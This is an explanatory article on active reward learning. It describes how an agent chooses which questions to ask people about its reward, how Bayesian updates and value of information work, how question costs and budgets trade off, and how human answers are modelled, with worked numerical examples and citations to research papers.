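# Active reward learning: how an agent decides what to ask people about its reward, and what each question costs

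## Why an agent would ask about its reward

Active reward learning is a family of methods for a machine that must act on someone's behalf without knowing exactly what that person wants. The machine, which researchers call an agent, may be a robot or a computer program. It can ask the person questions, but each one takes at least some time and patience. The methods determine which questions the agent asks, when it stops, and how it uses the answers. The idea developed in decision theory and robotics, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

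### A robot at the kitchen table

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the arm, plates and glasses. An *action* is one movement of the arm. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the robot does in each state. Following it from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* gives each trajectory a score. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can.

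Suppose the robot loses one point for every second it takes and gains θ points for every centimetre it keeps between its arm and the nearest glass. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes 5 cm from a glass, so it scores 5θ − 10. Route B takes 20 seconds and keeps 30 cm away, so it scores 30θ − 20. Route B is better whenever θ is above 0.4. The engineer can measure the time and the distance, but θ depends on whether the glasses are heirlooms or plastic cups, and only the household knows that.

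If an engineer leaves θ out, the robot takes Route A in every home, and if the engineer guesses it too high, the robot creeps around a plastic cup. A reward function written in advance can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the goal. Robot grasping is well studied, and researchers have devised many measures of how stable a grasp is. Yet Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active Reward Learning* that robots that learned from a person guiding the arm by hand grasped better than robots that relied on those measures. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, add tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation, which people judge by ideas like safety and enjoyment. Writing those ideas into a formula for an agent that lacks them may take too much work to be practical.

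Using the same utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) for everyone can overlook preferences that change the best decision. For example, two tests in pregnancy detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but both raise the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians often used one "universal" utility function, and so recommended testing to every woman over 35. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) found that the best choice in their model depended heavily on how the individual woman felt about the risk of miscarriage and the risk of a chromosomal abnormality.

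Instead of being given a written reward, an agent can learn it from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person do the task and works out which reward function would explain what it saw. This requires a person who is good at the task, and some skills are hard to demonstrate to a robot. Daniel and colleagues give the example of throwing a basketball. The demonstrations also cover only the situations that happened to come up, so a hundred recordings of someone clearing a table with no glasses on it carry no information about θ.

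An active learner chooses which situations to ask about. It can ask about a glass beside a plate, because its guesses about θ lead to different routes there. The data can keep the same format, such as a person's comparisons between pairs of routes, but the agent now chooses each new pair based on the answers so far.

### What the agent can ask

A question here means any request for information about the reward. The main kinds make quite different demands on the person.

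| Kind of question | At the kitchen table | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two behaviours | Which of these two routes do you prefer? | Watch both and pick one |
| Rate one behaviour | How good was that grasp, from 0 to 10? | Keep the scale steady from one rating to the next |
| Label a state | The arm is here and the glass is there. What should it do now? | Know the right action, or judge how good the situation is |
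| Choose between candidate rewards | Should a centimetre of clearance count for 0.2 seconds or 0.8? | Foresee how the robot would behave under each |
| Answer in words | What should the robot be careful about? | Put the wish into a sentence |

Comparisons are popular because people judge better in relative than in absolute terms, but a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings for this reason. They cite a review of psychological experiments in which people could transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied along one dimension, which corresponds to telling apart about three to fifteen levels. Those experiments used simple stimuli, so they do not show that a person can sort robot grasps into fifteen grades. Daniel and colleagues also accept that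 human ratings are very noisy and include the noise in their model.

An agent also has to interpret simple praise and blame carefully. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) draws on studies in which people rewarded or punished an agent based on how well it did compared with what they had expected. Someone who expected the agent to drop a plate may therefore praise a mediocre grasp.

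A person asked about candidate rewards has to predict what a number will make the robot do, as the engineer did at the start of this section, even though candidate rewards look like the most direct thing to ask about. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the intended reward. The written function probably produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, but many different reward functions would have produced the same behaviour there.

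Instructions in words are easy for a person to give, but they leave the agent with most of the work of interpreting them. A sentence such as "avoid the rug" has no reward value of its own, so Jeon and colleagues link it to the reward through all the trajectories that stay off the rug. They treat other kinds of feedback similarly, as choices from a set of options that each stand for some robot behaviour. Their scheme also covers feedback the agent didn't ask for, such as a person pushing the robot's arm aside or switching the robot off.

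### What an answer does to a belief

The agent has to keep track of what it has learned. It does so with a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of θ. The belief it holds before any answer is the *prior*, which may come from what other people wanted. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(θ | answer) ∝ P(answer | question, θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the results are scaled to add up to one. The middle term, the *response model*, is the probability that a person with that θ would give that answer.

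In a simple version of the two-route example, every household is either cautious (θ = 0.8) or hurried (θ = 0.2). Based on earlier customers, the robot estimates that 30% of households are cautious. It shows a person both routes and asks which is better, assuming that people pick the one they prefer nine times in ten. The person picks Route B, the slow one. The rule gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for cautious and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for hurried. Dividing 0.27 by the total, 0.34, gives a 79% probability that the household is cautious.

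The person's answer changes which route the robot should take. Each route's score is linear in θ, so the robot can compare the routes using the average of θ under its belief. Before the question, that average was 0.38, just under the threshold of 0.4, so Route A had the higher expected score. After the answer, the average is about 0.68, and Route B has the higher expected score. If the person had picked Route A, the robot would have stayed with Route A. Averaged over the two possible answers, asking raises the expected score by 2.35 points, which is the question's *value of information*. A point in this example is a second of the robot's time, so the question is hardly worth interrupting someone for a single table, but it almost certainly is if the robot will clear the same table every evening.

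An agent should not ask a question when no answer would change what it does. If 5% of households in the example were cautious instead of 30%, the average of θ would stay below 0.4 after either answer. The robot would know more about the household but would still take Route A.

### Where the idea came from

Decision analysts were asking people about their utilities long before there were robots to instruct. Their standard tool, which dates to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s, is the *standard gamble*. The person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the person's choice changes, and that value of *p* is the utility of the certain outcome. People find these questions hard and often contradict themselves. Chajewska and colleagues, whose prenatal model had 108 outcomes,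 therefore did not try to find the whole utility function. They estimated a prior from earlier patients, then repeatedly asked the question with the highest value of information and updated their belief. They stopped once the expected loss from acting on that belief fell below a threshold.

The test used 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women. Depending on the mother's age, the method needed on average 2.3 to 3.9 questions under the looser of two thresholds on expected loss, and 5.9 to 9.0 under the stricter one. Under the looser threshold, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.28. The threshold limits only the expected loss, so a woman with unusual preferences can lose much more. The answers came from the stored utility functions, so the test left out the fatigue and inconsistency of a real interview.

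Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added the possibility of wrong answers and a cost for each question, and planned whole sequences of questions instead of choosing them one at a time. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models sequential decisions in which part of the state is hidden, in this case what the person wants.) He built an example in which no single answer could change the decision, but a few questions in a row would have led to a better choice. The method of Chajewska and colleagues would ask nothing in that case. Boutilier's own software often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he attributed to crude approximations, and he called the results preliminary.

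*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) applied the same idea to inverse reinforcement learning a few years later. The agent names a state, and the expert shows the right action there. To choose the state, the agent samples many reward functions from its belief, computes the best policy for each, and finds where those policies differ most. Differences between the reward functions themselves would be a poor guide, because in a state with only one available action, every reward function leads to the same behaviour. No number of these questions can remove all uncertainty about the reward, since several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) presented another algorithm for requesting informative demonstrations.

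Daniel and colleagues had a real robot arm learn to grasp while also learning from an expert's ratings what counts as a good grasp. After each batch of attempts, a statistical model predicts the expert's rating of every attempt and how uncertain that prediction is. A scoring rule, called an acquisition function, then picks one attempt. The robot repeats it for the expert only if the model's uncertainty is large compared with the noise in the ratings. Otherwise, it continues with the predicted ratings. A policy that never produces a decent grasp gives the expert nothing useful to rate, and a poor reward model sends the policy in the wrong direction. A reward function learned on a box also helped teach the robot to grasp a pestle. The journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), introduced a new scoring rule. Krueger and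 colleagues took up the same motive in what they call active reinforcement learning, where the agent incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward.

Most earlier work relied on a few features that someone had chosen, such as speed or distance. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. As Jeon and colleagues describe this line of work, people say which of two trajectories they prefer, and the reward function is itself a neural network that works on raw input. This made the method usable for tasks that nobody could reduce to a few features. But training finds only the one set of weights that best fits the answers, whereas the earlier Bayesian methods kept a probability for every candidate reward function. A single best fit contains no measure of its own uncertainty, and an agent needs that measure to choose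 its next question.

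## The joint problem: which questions to ask and what to do with the answers

The problem is easiest to state for an agent that asks all its questions first and then acts. The agent starts with what Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls a rewardless Markov decision process: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a discount factor, which makes later reward count for less. With these the agent can predict what any policy would do, but not how good the result would be.

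The agent also has a prior over θ, a set of questions it may ask, and a response model P(answer | question, θ). Either each question subtracts c from the agent's reward, or the agent may ask at most k questions, or both. The response model can be very simple. Boutilier, for example, uses a fixed error rate for each type of question. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) allows any kind of feedback for which a response model can be written, including rankings and corrections. But it assumes that answers are independent given θ, which rules out a person who misunderstands the task and repeats the same mistake in every answer.

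A solution has two parts. The question policy, σ, reads the questions and answers so far and either picks the next question or stops. The action rule, δ, then turns the finished record of questions and answers, h, into a policy for acting. The agent looks for the pair with the highest value of

J(σ, δ) = E[ G(δ(h), θ) − c × N(h) ], with N(h) ≤ k for every record h

G(π, θ) is the expected return, the reward that policy π collects on average when the true parameter is θ. N(h) is the number of questions in the record. Since the agent doesn't know the true θ, E averages over values of θ drawn from the prior and over the answers that a person with each θ might give. Setting c to zero removes the penalty for asking questions, and letting k grow without limit removes the budget.

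A question policy can choose all its questions before seeing any answers. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), the agent looks for candidate functions that nearly agree on the points it has already chosen, and adds the point on which two of them can still differ most. This requires no answers, so the person receives the whole list in one batch. An adaptive policy with the same number of questions can always do at least as well, because it could follow the fixed list. But several people can work through a batch at once.

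The objective also averages the scores of people with different values of θ, which makes sense only if those scores share a scale. Multiplying all of one person's scores by five changes the average, and possibly the agent's decision, but none of that person's choices, even between gambles. The scale therefore can't be inferred from choices alone. Boutilier gives every utility function the same range, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. He concedes in a footnote that averaging over utility functions needs further assumptions, and suggests that readers uneasy about this think of the numbers as money.

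### A worked example

Suppose θ has two possible values, θ₁ with probability 0.7 and θ₂ with probability 0.3, and the agent can take one of three actions.

| Action | Payoff under θ₁ | Payoff under θ₂ | Expected payoff before any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent acts now, it takes A and expects 7. Suppose it can instead ask one question, whether θ is θ₁ or θ₂, and the person answers correctly with probability 0.9.

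The person answers "θ₁" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ₁ is then 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95, and the agent takes A with an expected payoff of about 9.5. The person answers "θ₂" with probability 0.34. The probability of θ₂ is then 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and the agent switches to B with an expected payoff of about 7.9. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall expected payoff of 9.0. A shorter calculation gives the same result, because the agent collects 10 when the answer is correct and nothing when it is wrong, and 0.9 × 10 = 9.0.

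The value of information is therefore 9.0 − 7 = 2.0, and the agent should ask if the question costs less than that.

If action B is removed, the agent still takes A after "θ₁", but its best action after "θ₂" is the safe action C, which has a payoff of 6. Its expected payoff is 6.3 + 0.34 × 6 = 8.34, so the same question is worth only 1.34. If asking subtracts 1.50 from the payoff, only an agent that has B should ask. Yet both agents have the same belief, would ask the same person the same question, and would learn the same amount about θ.

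The value of a question also depends on the tasks the agent may face later. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks on websites for a particular user. In that setting, a seat preference can be worth asking about while the agent is booking a hotel, if the user is likely to want a flight later.

### Why the two parts need each other

Improving the question policy and the action rule one at a time can miss a better combination, even in the three-action example. Suppose asking subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and the agent starts out never asking and taking A whatever it hears, for an expected reward of 7. Changing only the action rule doesn't help, because A is the best action when no answer comes. Changing only the question policy so that the agent asks loses 0.5, because the agent will take A anyway. If both parts change, the agent can ask and follow the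 answer, which raises its expected reward to 8.5.

They can avoid the trap by starting from the end. Once the questions are over, the agent has a belief about θ and only has to act on it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use a convenient earlier result here: the best policy under a belief is the best policy for the average reward function under that belief. The last column of the table above shows such averages. Any method that can plan for a known reward can therefore supply the action rule, one record at a time. The question policy then gets judged by what the agent would do after each answer:

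value of information = Σ P(answer) × max E[G(π, θ) | answer] − max E[G(π, θ)]

The maximum in both terms is over policies π, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The first maximum sits inside the sum because the agent may choose a different policy after each answer. If the agent had to commit to one policy for all answers, the two terms would be equal and every question would have zero value.

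Zhang and colleagues also adapt a theorem about multiple-choice questions with a fixed number of options. If the person always answers correctly, the agent loses nothing by considering only questions of the form "which of these policies would you prefer?" The agent can convert any best question into this form by replacing each option with the policy it would adopt after that answer, and the new question is just as good. In the worked example, the agent could ask a person who never errs whether she would rather have A or B.

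The theorem is hard to apply directly because a policy covers every situation that might arise, which is a lot for a person to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore search first for a good question about policies, then for a question about short trajectories whose answer would best predict the answer to the first.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how an agent wastes questions when it ignores which routes it can take. A robot on a grid with walls has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. An agent trying to learn the whole reward function asks about all four. But given the walls and the limit on moves, only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the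 agent only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to find out which the person likes better.

### A budget and a price

Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask only one question because the operator's time and attention are limited. Boutilier sets no limit on the number of questions but assigns each one a cost for the effort of answering it. For a large group of people, these two problems are nearly the same.

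Suppose a company runs the agent from the example in 100 households, and B is unavailable in 50 of them. If the company limits the agents to 50 questions in total, it does best to ask in the households that have B, where each question gains 2.0. It could get the same result without a limit by setting the cost of a question to any amount between 1.34 and 2.0, such as 1.50, for every agent. Each agent could then decide whether to ask without information about the other 99.

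The general tool is the Lagrange multiplier, which turns a limit into a price. To maximise the expected return while keeping the expected number of questions at or below k, one chooses a number λ ≥ 0 and maximises

E[G] − λ × (E[N] − k)

Since λ × k is constant, it doesn't affect the best policy, and dropping it leaves the objective with price c = λ. The right λ reflects how much reward one more question would bring. With 50 questions for the 100 households, one more would add 1.34 to the reward and one fewer would reduce it by 2.0, so any λ between 1.34 and 2.0 works. With 75 questions, λ has to be exactly 1.34. The agents without B are then indifferent about asking, and the company must still pick which 25 of their households get a question.

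This equivalence holds for a limit on the *average* number of questions, but a limit on every conversation is stricter. With a penalty per question, the agent can ask more questions when a person's answers contradict each other and fewer when the first answer settles the matter. A cap of k allows at most k questions in either case.

Setting a price per question also works badly when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 with no answers or one answer, and 14 with two. It asks both questions at any price below 2 and neither at any price above 2, and no price makes it ask exactly one. If the limit is an average of one question per person, the company can ask both questions of a randomly chosen half of the people, for an expected reward of 12. If the limit is one question for each person, the expected reward stays at 10.

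An agent with a question budget but no cost per question has no reason to save questions. It can always ignore an answer, so in expectation a free question never hurts, and it may keep asking until the budget is gone. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* tested this by removing the cost term from the rule that selects questions. The agent did slightly better on its tasks, with a utility gain of 0.070, but it asked 1.79 times as many questions. After subtracting the cost of those questions to users, at the same rate as before, its net utility fell by 0.257.

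The cost a model assigns to a question can largely determine when asking is worthwhile. In *When to Ask a Question* (2026), an AI assistant has to match a user's preferences on several yes-or-no points. It may ask about some and must guess the rest. The user's utility is the number of points minus the number of questions and wrong guesses, so a question lowers utility as much as a mistake does. If the assistant picks the likelier option, an unaided guess is wrong at most half the time. A question that reveals only that point therefore lowers utility by 1 and saves at most 0.5 on average. With these weights, asking is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess other preferences. The paper also tests other ratios of cost to benefit.

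Some methods include a cost implicitly. The robot in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) computes the value of several possible questions and asks the best one only if its value exceeds a threshold, which acts as the cost of asking. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for finding designs that balance several aims, divides the expected improvement by the cost instead of subtracting the cost. The two calculations can favour different questions. If one question is worth 2.0 and costs 1.0, and another is worth 0.5 and costs 0.1, subtraction favours the first, with a net gain of 1.0 against 0.4, while division favours the second, which gains 5 per unit of cost against 2. Division suits an agent with a fixed budget for questions of unequal cost, since it can ask many low-cost ones. But the ratio alone can't determine when the agent should stop, because it is positive even for a question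 worth less than its cost.

### Planning over beliefs

Boutilier treats the whole problem as a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is the person's utility function, which corresponds to θ here and never changes. The agent can ask a question or make a final decision. The answer to a question is an observation, whose probabilities are given by the response model. A decision ends the process and yields its expected utility under the true θ. For the agents in this section, the decision is which policy to carry out.

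Turner makes the same reduction for an *assistance game*, in which a person and an agent share one reward but only the person knows θ. If the person's behaviour is fixed in advance, only the agent has choices to make, so the game becomes a POMDP. In his version the person announces the full reward function at a random moment, so the agent has nothing to ask and can only prepare.

The agent never sees θ, but it doesn't need to remember the whole conversation either. Two records that lead to the same belief call for the same next step. It can therefore plan over beliefs, starting with the case in which no questions remain. Write V₀(b) for the value of acting at once with belief b, and Vⱼ(b) for the value of holding belief b with up to j questions left:

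V₀(b) = max E[G(π, θ) | b], over policies π

Vⱼ(b) = the larger of V₀(b) and max { −c + Σ P(answer | q, b) × Vⱼ₋₁(b after the answer) }, over questions q

The agent computes these values by backward induction, starting with V₀ for every belief it might reach, then V₁ from V₀, and so on up to Vₖ. At each belief, it stops asking if acting at once has a higher value than asking another question. In the worked example, a belief is a single number, the probability of θ₁, so the step from V₀ to V₁ fits in a table. The figures in the table leave out the cost of asking.

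| Probability of θ₁ | Best action now, and its value | Value after one answer | Value of the question | Action after the answer "θ₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | C, 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | B |
| 0.70 | A, 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | B |
| 0.90 | A, 9.0 | 9.18 | 0.18 | C |
| 0.95 | A, 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | A |

If a question costs 1.0, an agent with one question left should ask it when the probability of θ₁ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise act without asking. The last column shows why the question becomes less valuable as the agent grows more confident. At 0.90, an answer of "θ₂" makes θ₁ and θ₂ equally likely, so the agent chooses C. At 0.95, the same answer is too weak to change the agent's choice of A.

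Boutilier doesn't limit the number of questions, so his equation has the same function V on both sides, and a program has to approach the solution by repeated updates. The printed equation adds the cost of a question to its value, so the cost has to be a negative number there. He also multiplies the value of what follows a question by a discount factor, which acts as a second cost. In one of his test problems, where the agent bids for four goods, a question costs 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. If the agent expects a utility of 0.6 after the answer, the discount subtracts 0.03, three times the stated cost.

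One advantage of this approach is that the agent does the heavy computation before it interacts with any user. The resulting plan covers every possible prior, so the agent can start with a different prior for a new user without computing a new plan.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Backward induction requires a value for every belief the agent could reach, and there are far too many to compute. If the agent asks ten yes-or-no questions, choosing each from the same 100, there are 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible sequences of questions and answers. If answers are independent given θ, their order doesn't affect the belief, but about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations remain. For each one, the agent must find the best policy for a different average reward function, which in reinforcement learning can take a full training run.

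Questions about policies add to the number of possible questions. A grid with 20 squares and four possible moves in each has about a trillion policies that always make the same move in a given square, and about 6 × 10²³ pairs of them to compare.

When θ can take any value in a range, the agent can't list its beliefs, so it has to describe them with a family of curves. Boutilier uses mixtures, which are weighted combinations of simple distributions. Each answer can double the number of components, so a belief that began as one component could have about a million after 20 answers. Standard POMDP methods for a finite number of states rely on the value function being made of flat pieces, as V₀ is in the example, and Boutilier points out that they don't carry over to this case. He fits quadratic functions to the values of questions instead.

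His program took about 3.3 hours to run 160,000 updates on a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, using a computer from the early 2000s. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took 0.57 seconds on average, or about 38 hours for the 240,000 he ran. Modern hardware would cut these times a great deal, but both problems are tiny compared with a household task. After these updates, the program needed only a few hundredths of a second to choose the next step.

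To handle mixtures, Boutilier computes the value of a question for each component and takes the weighted average. His proof that this is exact holds for a final decision, whose expected payoff is already an average, but fails for a question. The worked example is a counterexample. Its belief can be written as a mixture of "certainly θ₁" with weight 0.7 and "certainly θ₂" with weight 0.3. An agent certain of θ could collect 10 either way, so the averaging rule values the question at 10 − c, while the true value is 9.0 − c. The rule assumes the agent knows which component is right, but the agent must choose one action for the whole mixture, so the average can only match or exceed the true value. This error may have contributed to the needless questions that Boutilier's program asked.

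The difficulty remains even with more computing power. Turner notes that solving POMDPs in general is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Ordinary Markov decision processes, with a known reward and nothing hidden, can be solved efficiently. POMDPs whose hidden part never changes could in principle be easier than the general case. But Bıyık and colleagues point to a closely related result that finding the true reward parameter with as few questions as possible is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast method that works in every case. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) still describe the decision problems in assistance games as intractable, and say that researchers had explored such games only in simple settings.

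Most methods therefore choose one question at a time, as Chajewska and colleagues did, instead of planning the whole conversation. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes this one-step approach as the state of the art. The agent then needs a score to rank individual questions and a response model good enough to predict the answers.

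## How the agent models the person's answers

In the worked example, the person answered correctly nine times in ten, whatever the question. Real people make more mistakes when the options are close. Someone with heirloom glasses will seldom choose a route that brushes past them, but might choose either of two routes that keep 30 and 31 cm away. The standard response model reproduces this pattern by tying the probability of a choice to the difference in reward:

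P(person picks A over B | θ) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))]

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options under the person's θ. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two options, the denominator is the sum of the exponential terms for all of them, and researchers call the result the Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same form in physics.

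In the kitchen-table example, the cautious household (θ = 0.8) scores Route B 10 points above Route A, and the hurried one (θ = 0.2) scores Route A 5 points above Route B. With β = 0.22, the cautious household picks its better route 90% of the time, but the hurried household does so only 75% of the time because its two scores are closer together. Since one hurried household in four would also answer "Route B", that answer raises the probability that the household is cautious from 30% to only 61%, compared with 79% under a fixed accuracy of 0.9.

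### Where the exponential comes from

One derivation of the formula assumes that the person misperceives the rewards. In the version in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the person multiplies each option's reward by β, adds a random error, and picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. A larger β gives the rewards more weight relative to the errors.

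Jeon and colleagues reach the same formula without a theory of perception. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the agent knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε points on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would build in something the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore looks for the probabilities pᵢ that maximise

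−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢRᵢ = (highest reward) − ε and Σ pᵢ = 1

Lagrange multipliers, used earlier to replace a limit on questions with a penalty on each question, work here too. With β as the multiplier for the first condition and μ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + βRᵢ + μ = 0, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(βRᵢ). A larger shortfall ε means a smaller β. The cautious household above picks the wrong route one time in ten and loses 10 points when it does, so its ε is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

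At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, she always picks the best option, so each answer rules out every θ under which another option scores higher. If she then picks the wrong option by accident, the agent could permanently rule out the true θ.

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A household that picks Route B nine times in ten may have a strong preference and answer carelessly, or a weak preference and answer carefully, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration reward function, which means asking about options whose rewards the researcher already knows. Many methods set β to 1, which fixes the unit of reward so that one point is the gap at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time. The choice of unit doesn't affect which behaviour ranks highest,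 but if the agent incurs a penalty c for each question, c must be in the same unit.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the answer probabilities. They describe how developers of language models apply the formula to pairs of responses to the same prompt, fitting a reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

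### Feedback that isn't a comparison

The same formula covers the other kinds of feedback that Jeon and colleagues treat as choices. It needs a *choice set* C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour:

P(person does c | θ, C) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))]), summed over all c′ in C

When someone switches a robot off, for example, C contains "switch off" and "do nothing". The grounding maps "switch off" to the robot's motion so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The robot can then treat the switch-off as a comparison in which the person preferred the first trajectory to the second.

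A person who can give several kinds of feedback also reveals something by choosing among them. In one simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a robot moved towards a goal near lava, and a simulated person could either correct its path or switch it off. When every correction led through lava, switching the robot off was the sensible choice. A robot that took the unused option into account became more confident that lava was bad and had lower regret. This advantage depended on how rationally the person chose, and disappeared when she chose at random. The robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In the environments the researchers tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

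### Questions people can answer

The response model also determines which questions look worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that doesn't know how fast it should move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If people never made mistakes, the ideal question would split this range in half. Asking whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second does that, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Asking them to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second also splits the range at 5, and most people could answer.

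Suppose a person's reward falls by one point for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the speed she prefers, and β is 1. If she chooses between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the rewards differ by at most 0.2 points, so she picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, and her answer carries less than a hundredth of a bit. If the choice is between 2 and 8 m/s, someone who prefers 4 m/s picks the better speed 88% of the time, and someone who prefers 1 m/s almost always does. Averaged over all the speeds people might prefer, the answer to this second question carries about three quarters of a bit.

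Bıyık and colleagues compared two scores for ranking questions. *Volume removal*, a popular score at the time, favours questions whose answers should eliminate as much of the belief as possible. Its flaw is that, under the Boltzmann model, a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. Information gain instead favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

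The researchers tested both scores on people. Fifteen judged a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 judged a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 studies if the methods were equally easy). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot. In those two tasks, participants then watched the behaviour that each method had learned and preferred the information-gain result (p < 0.05). The groups were small, and the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features of the task, which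 encouraged consistent answers.

A robot can also let people say that two options are "about equal". The model then needs a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 1, a person who sees two equally good options answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If one option is 4 points better, "about equal" falls to 4%. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, offering "about equal" as an answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning, even when the robot had to work out each user's δ. The user study didn't offer this answer, so the evidence comes from simulated people who followed the formula.

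### What the person pays attention to

A question also affects what the person thinks the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it shows one low route that stacks them correctly and one high route that doesn't stack them at all. A person watching concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes. The paper proposes showing two routes that differ in height but both end with the dishes stacked correctly. In its simulations and user studies, robots that balanced gaining information with showing their progress learned as fast as robots that chose questions only for information, and people had a better idea of what the robot had learned.

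Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build attention into the response model. A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug away from a laptop and forget about its distance from people. A single β can't describe someone who is careful about one thing and careless about another, so they give each feature its own:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σ βₗwₗ(φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))]

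Here φₗ(A) is the value of feature *l* for trajectory A, such as its distance from the laptop, and wₗ is the weight the person gives that feature. These weights make up θ. If βₗ is zero, the feature does not affect the answer.

The robot starts from demonstrations, then uses an earlier detection method and a language model to sort the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. It can also add an explanation that names these features and asks the person to focus on them. When it does, it sets β to zero for all other features.

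The researchers simulated a robot arm in 20 set-ups, each with one or two neglected features. Compared with standard active learning from the same demonstrations, the revised starting belief improved the reward by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a single set-up, where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed.

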